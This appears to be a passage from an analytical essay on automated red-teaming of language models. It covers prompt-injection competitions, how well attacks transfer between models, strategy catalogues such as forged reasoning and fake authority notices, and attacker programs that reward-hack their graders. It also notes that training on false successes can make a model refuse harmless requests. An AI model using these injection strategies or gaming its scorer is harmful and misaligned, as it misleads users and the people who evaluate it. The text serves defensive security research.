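Replacing a few top attackers with one program could leave a test just as dependent on a limited source of ideas. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks when trained against one defender. Training against several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, produced more variety.

Damianakis and Psounis tested two versions of their attacker, AutoPI, against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. One version refined a strong existing attack, and the other tried every technique in their catalogue. Each version had up to 529 attempts per scenario.

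| Method | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Refining a strong attack | 67.0% | 20 |
| Trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 |

Three rival programs each succeeded with at most 22 techniques. An organiser that wants coverage should therefore choose a program partly for the variety of its techniques, much as it would recruit people with different specialities.

Programs can also complement each other. On 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, the version of AutoPI that tried every technique broke 14, while two other programs broke 16 and 15. Although AutoPI broke the fewest, two of its 14 were scenarios that neither of the others broke.

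The best program broke only 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target. Some of the other 91 may be safe, but a skilled person or a better program might break others.

### AI agents in software security

A second comparison comes from software security, where successes are usually easier to verify. In June 2025 an automated tester built by the company XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks accounts by the reputation they earn from reports. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them.

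Autonomous agents supplied under 1% of HackerOne's valid reports that year, and a program can lead the ranking by finding common flaws on many websites, so a high rank does not mean the platform could do without people.

A direct contest is a better test of an agent's ability. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it made more false reports than people and struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. Existing agents did worse than most of the professionals. As in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, a good program performed like a strong individual but did not beat the best person.

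By October 2026, AI-assisted researchers were finding serious flaws in some of the most widely used software. That month, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Critical flaws in such widely examined code are the kind of find one would expect from top researchers. It is hard to tell from this case how much the researchers contributed. They may have chosen where to look, checked the models' suggestions or done most of the analysis themselves.

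### Does AI widen or narrow the gap between researchers?

The effect of AI on concentration depends on who uses it and how much it helps them. Suppose that one researcher finds 20 bugs and nine others find two each. Four cases give very different results:

| Effect of the AI tool | Top researcher's finds | Other nine's finds | Top researcher's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 18 | 53% |
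| Five extra finds for everyone | 25 | 63 | 28% |
| Twice as many finds for everyone | 40 | 36 | 53% |
| Twice as many finds for the top researcher only | 40 | 18 | 69% |

Some evidence supports the second case, in which AI helps beginners catch up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that takes goals in ordinary language and runs the attacks itself. In about three hours, it ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout and succeeded in about 85% of them, with no code written by people. Anyone with such a tool could repeat known attacks on a weakly protected model. The rise in successful newcomers to Google's bounty program in 2025 also suggests that AI is helping beginners.

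The gap may be wider for difficult finds. Google's most valuable bugs still tapered off later that year despite the extra newcomers, and using AI well on a hard target takes judgement. Nasr and colleagues had to design a separate score for each defence they attacked with a trained model, and one of these models learned to get high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. Someone who didn't notice this would have wasted computing time and might have reported a false success.

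Automation can also concentrate activity among a few people who use it heavily. On Crucible, the most active user made 37,698 attempts, 18% of the total, while the median user made 18.

Access to the strongest automated attackers may soon matter as much as skill. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red from the public because criminals could use it, but this also prevents independent researchers from using it to check the company's models. With weaker tools, they might find nothing in a model that a well-equipped attacker could break. Developers could reduce this problem by letting trusted outside testers direct their strongest automated attackers, which would combine the programs' persistence with the testers' ideas.

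## How expert attacks are turned into automated tests

A developer can easily rerun an expert's successful attack on every new model, and software can reuse the strategy behind it. Automating the skill of inventing new strategies is much harder, and the evidence that anyone has done so is weak.

Suppose a hotel gets AI assistants to rank it first by hiding a fake notice from the booking site on its web page. The attack is the exact text of the notice. The strategy is to pose as an authority that the assistant trusts, which might also work on a page about flights. The skill is the ability to think of that strategy, and of a new one after developers block the first.

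### Reusing the attacks themselves

Gray Swan's two large competitions each produced a test set. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers of the 2025 challenge filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5), so nearly every combination had the full five, and robust models contributed about as many attacks as weak ones.

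For the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. This set is less balanced, because attackers rarely or never succeeded in many of the combinations. With 41 scenarios, the set could include at most 369 attacks per model. It includes 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran the attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others, to measure transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it first broke. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

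| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks in the set | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model worked on every other model about half the time or more, while attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, did not work on Opus 4.5 at all. The 2025 challenge showed the same tendency. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

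That is plausible, but the 44 attacks may contain only a few ideas. They came from about 60 successes, and if many are versions of one person's template, the 44–81% range mostly reflects that template. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, so the overall score is a poor measure of a strong model. A model that failed against all 44 and resisted every other attack would have an attack success rate of 1.6%, which looks excellent. Opus 4.5 scored 2.5%, or about 67 successful attacks, at least 22 of which must have come from those 44. Reporting results separately for each source model would avoid this problem.

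#### Why attacks fail when rerun

Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model each had originally broken. Even on the Claude and GPT models, up to half failed. This is partly because participants saw the model's response before submitting an attack, so one that worked by luck could enter the set as easily as a reliable one.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model because there were so many attacks, and they acknowledge that this can be unreliable. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single rerun, but only a 12.5% chance of failing all three of three independent reruns. Since a real attacker can try again, a developer should run each attack several times and record how often it works.

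Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios when tested with one attack per scenario from the 2025 set, but most failed in nearly all scenarios when tested with ten. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, so the attacks remained useful for testing at least some newer models.

### Recording the strategy

An exact text may stop working after a small change to a model, but the strategy behind it may survive. Dziemian and colleagues extracted the strategies in five steps:

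1. A language model labelled each submission with up to eight specific strategies and described each one, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. A second model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted them into nearly 1,000 groups.
3. A language model read ten examples from each group and wrote a name and summary for it.
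4. A more capable model condensed the groups into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand and settled at 27 strategies.
5. The researchers applied the 27 labels to all the attempts.

The list can help a tester decide where to start. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one type of agent, among agents that use software tools, coding agents and agents that operate a screen. Model families also had different weaknesses, but the most successful strategy overall, forging the model's own reasoning, was among the best against Claude, GPT and open models.

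But labels lose a lot of detail. On average, each of the 27 stands for more than 5,500 of the original descriptions, and most of the strategies had similar success rates. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how much execution can matter. The researchers studied 626 attempts to plant forged reasoning, all of which would get the same label in a list of strategies. Some were in the style of the model's real reasoning, and others had that style removed. They used the model's internal activity to measure how strongly it treated the planted text as its own thinking. In the lowest-scoring group, 9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 90% in the highest-scoring group.

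*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests that record only outcomes: they show a developer that an agent failed but not which condition made the failure possible. A more useful record would include that condition, the attack text and the versions that failed. For example, if an attack works only when it imitates a particular format, a tester can look for other places where imitating that format works.

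#### Strategy libraries and attackers that start from human examples

*AutoRISE* (2026) traces the use of human strategies in automated attacks to systems such as WildTeaming (2024), which collected tactics from real users' jailbreaks, and AutoDAN-Turbo (2024), which built a library of strategies in ordinary language. In those systems, researchers wrote a fixed program that turned strategies into attacks. AutoRISE instead lets an AI coding agent rewrite the program, so the agent can add stages or combine techniques in ways the designers did not plan.

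Two systems from August 2026 record experience in a form that other attackers can use. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) gives an attacking model seven tools, six of them from earlier research. At each turn, the attacker either uses a tool to change its attack or tries the attack on the target. The system then writes a short guide to which tools worked and how to combine them, and the attacker reads it before its next attempts.

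*JailbreakSkill* (2026) packages each known strategy as a separate module that an attacker can select for a particular target. After a series of attacks, the system diagnoses failures, revises or combines the modules, and adds the results to its library. The method raised the average attack success rate by 17.5 percentage points on one public set of harmful requests and 13.4 points on another. On the first set, the gain against GPT-5.4 was 48.6 points. Some revised modules also worked on new requests and models without further changes.

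These are large gains from strategies that people had mostly invented already. One reason may be that people try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The attempts in Gray Swan's later competition had about four strategy labels each, and there are 17,550 ways to choose four strategies from 27. Trying each combination once in each of the 41 scenarios on just one model would take about 720,000 attempts, more than twice as many as the participants made. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) argues that safety teams need to search systematically through known tactics as well as look for new ones.

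An attacker with a library can still get stuck. *Red-TTT* (2026) points out that most trained attackers stop learning once they face a real target. If such an attacker almost never produces the kind of attack that would work, extra attempts rarely help, just as hiring more testers with the same blind spot does not. Red-TTT continues to train its attacker on each target, which could lead it to attacks it would rarely have tried before, although it still has to find some sign of progress by chance.

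### Has software learned to invent attacks?

In a convincing demonstration, the automated attacker would start without human examples and find a kind of attack that experts did not already know. Both conditions are hard to establish. An attacker built on a language model may have learned from thousands of attacks in its original training data, even if nobody gave it examples later. And an attack that does not appear in one company's records may be familiar to participants in a public competition.

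OpenAI has made the strongest claims. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that its trained attacker had found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. That comparison is useful to OpenAI, but it covers only attacks the company had on record, so other people may already have known the strategies.

The best-documented example is GPT-Red's use of forged reasoning. People had been using the same basic strategy since at least spring 2025, although Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's use of it as independently novel. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists "faux reasoning" among the most common successful strategies in that year's challenge. In the later competition, the strategy appeared in nearly 14,000 attempts.

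GPT-Red's versions may have been more elaborate or more reliable than the human ones, and finding the strategy without being shown it would still be impressive. In the self-play experiments, the attacker began with simple attempts to override a model's rules and started forging reasoning only later, as the defending models improved, which suggests that competition pushed it towards better ideas. But this is evidence that software can rediscover a good human strategy, not that it can find one people have missed.

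Other results are also ambiguous:

- JailbreakSkill reports new strategies, such as presenting a request as an unfinished document. This resembles the fictional and role-playing frames that people already use.
- *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) notes that the expert and teaching roles in its automatically generated attacks resemble known jailbreaks that give the model a persona.
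- *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that training improved an attacker even on goals that were absent from its training. Pursuing a new goal is a useful skill, but an attacker can do it with old strategies.
- *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports the first automated attack to beat GPT-5's input classifier without human attacks as a starting point.

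The last result shows that software can break a strong defence without copying a human attack, so automated successes don't necessarily depend on an expert's earlier work. It is less clear how often software can do this, or whether it can find weaknesses as varied as those a group of people would find.

A fairer test of whether an automated attacker can invent strategies would have experts write down every strategy they know before it starts. Other experts could then judge its successful attacks alongside human ones, without knowing which were which. If they repeatedly singled out the program's attacks as fitting no known strategy, the case for invention would be much stronger.

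### When attackers learn to fool the scorer

An automated attacker learns from a score, and it may find ways to raise the score without breaking the model in any way that matters, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a particular problem when looking for new strategies, because an unfamiliar attack with a high score may only be fooling the scorer.

The attacker that Nasr and colleagues found repeating a string was trying to beat a defence called StruQ. It had to make the model output a target phrase, but it could choose both the phrase and the text around it. Repetition raised its score because language models tend to echo a repeated string, whether or not the defence works.

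Wallace and colleagues found attackers exploiting badly written rules. One target model was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grader would record an ordinary Chinese answer as a violation. The researchers also had to reject jailbreaks in which the attacker supplied the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the model would reveal nothing new.

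False successes matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks. If 500 of 1,000 attacks on a weak model work, the grader adds only five false successes. If five of 1,000 work on a robust model, it adds about ten, so two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. A trained attacker makes this worse because it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. If developers then train on the false successes, they may teach a model to refuse harmless requests without fixing any real weakness.

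Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. When Wallace and colleagues reran human attacks from Gray Swan's later competition on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person found that it was a mistake. Automated testing therefore still needs some expert time, although checking a few successes takes much less than finding them.

### Do captured attacks free experts or hide weaknesses?

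The main reason to capture attacks is to save human effort. Dziemian and colleagues' transfer experiment involved more than 39,000 reruns, which software can repeat for every new model, so hundreds of people do not have to retype old attacks whenever a developer releases an update. A library of known attacks can also help an organiser recognise repeats and reserve its largest rewards for new attacks. The best attackers would then have more reason to work on problems that software cannot yet solve.

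The main objection is that developers may mistake resistance to old attacks for resistance to attack in general. Nasr and colleagues compared a well-known fixed attack with their automated search:

| Target | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the automated search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
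| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% |

A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that three of these systems were completely secure. The comparison is somewhat extreme because the fixed test used a single template, and a set of several thousand attacks should reveal more. But even a large set can stop detecting weaknesses that a current attacker could find. All the human attacks that Wallace and colleagues reran failed against GPT-5.6, while new attacks from GPT-Red still succeeded a little under 4% of the time.

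Training on a fixed set makes this problem worse, since a model can learn to recognise the examples without becoming more robust to other attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on examples of prompt injection and reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded on the standard test. Nasr and colleagues argue that training gives real robustness only when the attacks adapt to the model during training, and even then only against the kinds of attack the training covers.

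OpenAI's results suggest that this approach helps. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a difficult set of forged-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. For one evaluation, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. On that test and others with tasks the model had not trained on, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results are better evidence than a test on familiar examples, but GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so the tests could miss weaknesses that its attacks don't target.

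CAISI also concluded from its own experiments on hijacking AI agents that evaluations need to adapt as new systems fix known problems. Developers can therefore use captured attacks to automate the repetitive part of experts' work, but a developer that used them to replace experts would gradually lose its ability to find new flaws. The organisers of the 2025 challenge planned to keep its test set private and refresh it through further competitions, which only works if skilled people continue to take part.

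### Who holds the attacks and who gets paid

Criminals could also use a set of working attacks, so organisers limit who can see it. After the later competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all the attacks. Other researchers can download the testing software and ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full set, but they cannot see most of the attacks.

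This arrangement is sensible for preventing misuse, but it keeps some of the most useful attacks from developers who need them. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Under the sharing rules, Anthropic and the two government bodies received them, but OpenAI and Google did not receive them directly. A developer could learn its model's score from a Gray Swan evaluation, but would find it harder to fix weaknesses without seeing the attacks that exposed them. If the original target's developer agreed, Gray Swan or the government bodies could give the relevant attacks to affected developers confidentially.

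The public received only 95 attacks, all of which broke Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model in the transfer experiment. These attacks are among the safest to publish, but also among the least useful for testing a strong model. An independent researcher who used them to compare the competition's closed models would probably find almost no difference between the models.

Attackers earned prizes during the competitions, and no prize category in the 2025 challenge depended on how often developers later reused an attack. The prize money averages about $37 per attack in the test set for the 2025 challenge and $15 for the later one. But the attacks vary widely in usefulness, since some are near-copies, while a single original one may help test models for years.

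Paying contributors again when their attacks expose flaws in later models would reward originality and give top attackers a reason to share their best work. But organisers would have to trace each attack to its author and decide how to divide the money when several people had used the same idea. A simpler option would be to pay a bonus for any attack that still works on a more robust model released after the competition. Organisers could check this with the reruns they already do, and the bonus would direct more money to the people who find the rare attacks that transfer.
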